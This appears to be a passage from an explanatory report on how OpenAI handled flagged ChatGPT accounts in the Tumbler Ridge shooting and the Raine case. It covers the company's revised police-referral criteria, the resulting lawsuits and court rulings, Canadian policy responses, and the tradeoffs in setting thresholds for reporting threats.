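Sixteen days after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. She said that OpenAI had consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and policing "several months ago" and had made its criteria more flexible. The company now recognised that someone might be about to commit violence without having discussed the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. She wrote that if OpenAI discovered the account it had banned in June 2025 today, it would refer the account to the police under the new criteria.

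In the example, this moves OpenAI from the bottom row of the table towards the middle one, so it would catch more attackers but also report more harmless people. O'Leary's statement shows that OpenAI now considers the old bar too high for a case like this one. It doesn't prove that the original decision broke the old rules, and she made it with hindsight, which makes warning signs look clearer.

O'Leary's wording implies that OpenAI changed its criteria months before the letter, which would probably put the change before the attack. OpenAI could then have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned, including Van Rootselaar's. Global News asked OpenAI exactly when the changes took effect but had not received an answer by the time it published its article.

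Solomon asked OpenAI to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether to refer it to the RCMP (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Solomon later said the company had agreed to review old cases. OpenAI's spokesperson did not specifically confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

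OpenAI also promised Canadian police a direct contact, better detection of banned people who return, and periodic checks on the thresholds in its automated systems. Those checks matter because human reviewers can assess only the conversations that the systems send them.

### Flags in the Raine case

Edelson PC had already sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to the firm, the complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that the company's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages but no meaningful intervention followed. OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death. Edelson PC (2026) wrote in an overview of lawsuits against AI companies that courts were still working through preliminary legal questions as of May.

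If the allegation is right, OpenAI's inaction would be harder to justify here than in the Tumbler Ridge case. The person at risk was the one typing, so OpenAI could have responded within the conversation, without sending anyone to his home. If a needless interruption is only one two-hundredth as bad as failing to help someone in danger, interrupting is justified when the probability of danger exceeds 1 / (1 + 200), or about 0.5%. Even a fairly unreliable flag would then be enough. But interruptions can also do harm, since a person in crisis may feel abandoned if the chatbot suddenly refuses to talk.

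The cases also differ in whether a person chose to ignore the flag. At least a dozen people at OpenAI knew about Van Rootselaar's account, and managers deliberately decided not to call the police. A monitoring system can also flag messages that no employee reads, in which case the failure is in what the operator set the system up to do after a flag. An incentive could still be involved, because interrupting conversations may make a chatbot less popular, but the allegation about flags doesn't by itself show that this was the reason.

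### The lawsuits

The parents of a girl whom Van Rootselaar critically wounded sued OpenAI in March 2026, according to The Associated Press (2026). Seven lawsuits in a California federal court followed in April and another 30 in September. David Eby, then British Columbia's premier, said OpenAI had caused the September lawsuits by walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province and the local school district then sued as well.

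Besides money, the families want a court order requiring OpenAI to notify the police of potential threats, as NBC Palm Springs (2026) reported in April. The province wants OpenAI to pay for a new school and to make ChatGPT safer. Altman has apologised for not alerting the police, but Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

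*OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reported that OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. In November, OpenAI asked the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, to dismiss all 41 lawsuits then before her, arguing that it had no duty to warn anyone. One plaintiff had relied on a duty to protect third parties that California law places on psychotherapists, and OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also claimed that the US Constitution's protection of free speech covers conversations with a chatbot, and that the law on defective products doesn't apply because ChatGPT is a service.

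None of these arguments depends on whether the June decision was sensible. If OpenAI wins its argument about the duty to warn, the court may never rule on whether its managers misjudged the risk or had a bad motive.

On 3 December 2026, Corley refused to keep most of the chats secret, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI had argued that publishing them could interfere with the RCMP's investigation, but no Canadian authority had formally asked for secrecy. She allowed the parties to black out instructions for making weapons and one person's name, and ordered them to file the rest of the complaints in full by 8 December. She is due to hear OpenAI's request to move the cases to Canada on 17 December. The chats should help show how alarming the flagged messages were, but they won't show what managers said to each other about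 them.

### Canadian policy

In February, federal ministers told OpenAI to change its safety rules quickly or they would impose changes through planned bills on privacy and online harms, according to The Logic. In November, after her party lost the provincial election, British Columbia's departing attorney general, Niki Sharma, was still pressing the federal government to change the Criminal Code to deal with AI. She also asked the incoming premier to continue the lawsuit.

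British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating and in September ordered OpenAI to hand over records of Van Rootselaar's exchanges with ChatGPT. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the demand for certain documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

People who want stronger rules disagree about what those rules should require. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told OPB that the case exposes the risk of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. The law professor Michael Geist disagrees with wider reporting and argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) for making companies more open about how they handle such cases.

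A reporting law would take the decision away from a company that has an incentive not to report, but legislators would still have to pick a threshold. If they required a report for every credible risk, the company in the example would send police the names of 1,089 people, 1,000 of them harmless. If they also punished companies for failing to report but not for reporting too much, a cautious company might send all 100,000 automated flags, and the police would have to find the 99 attackers among them.
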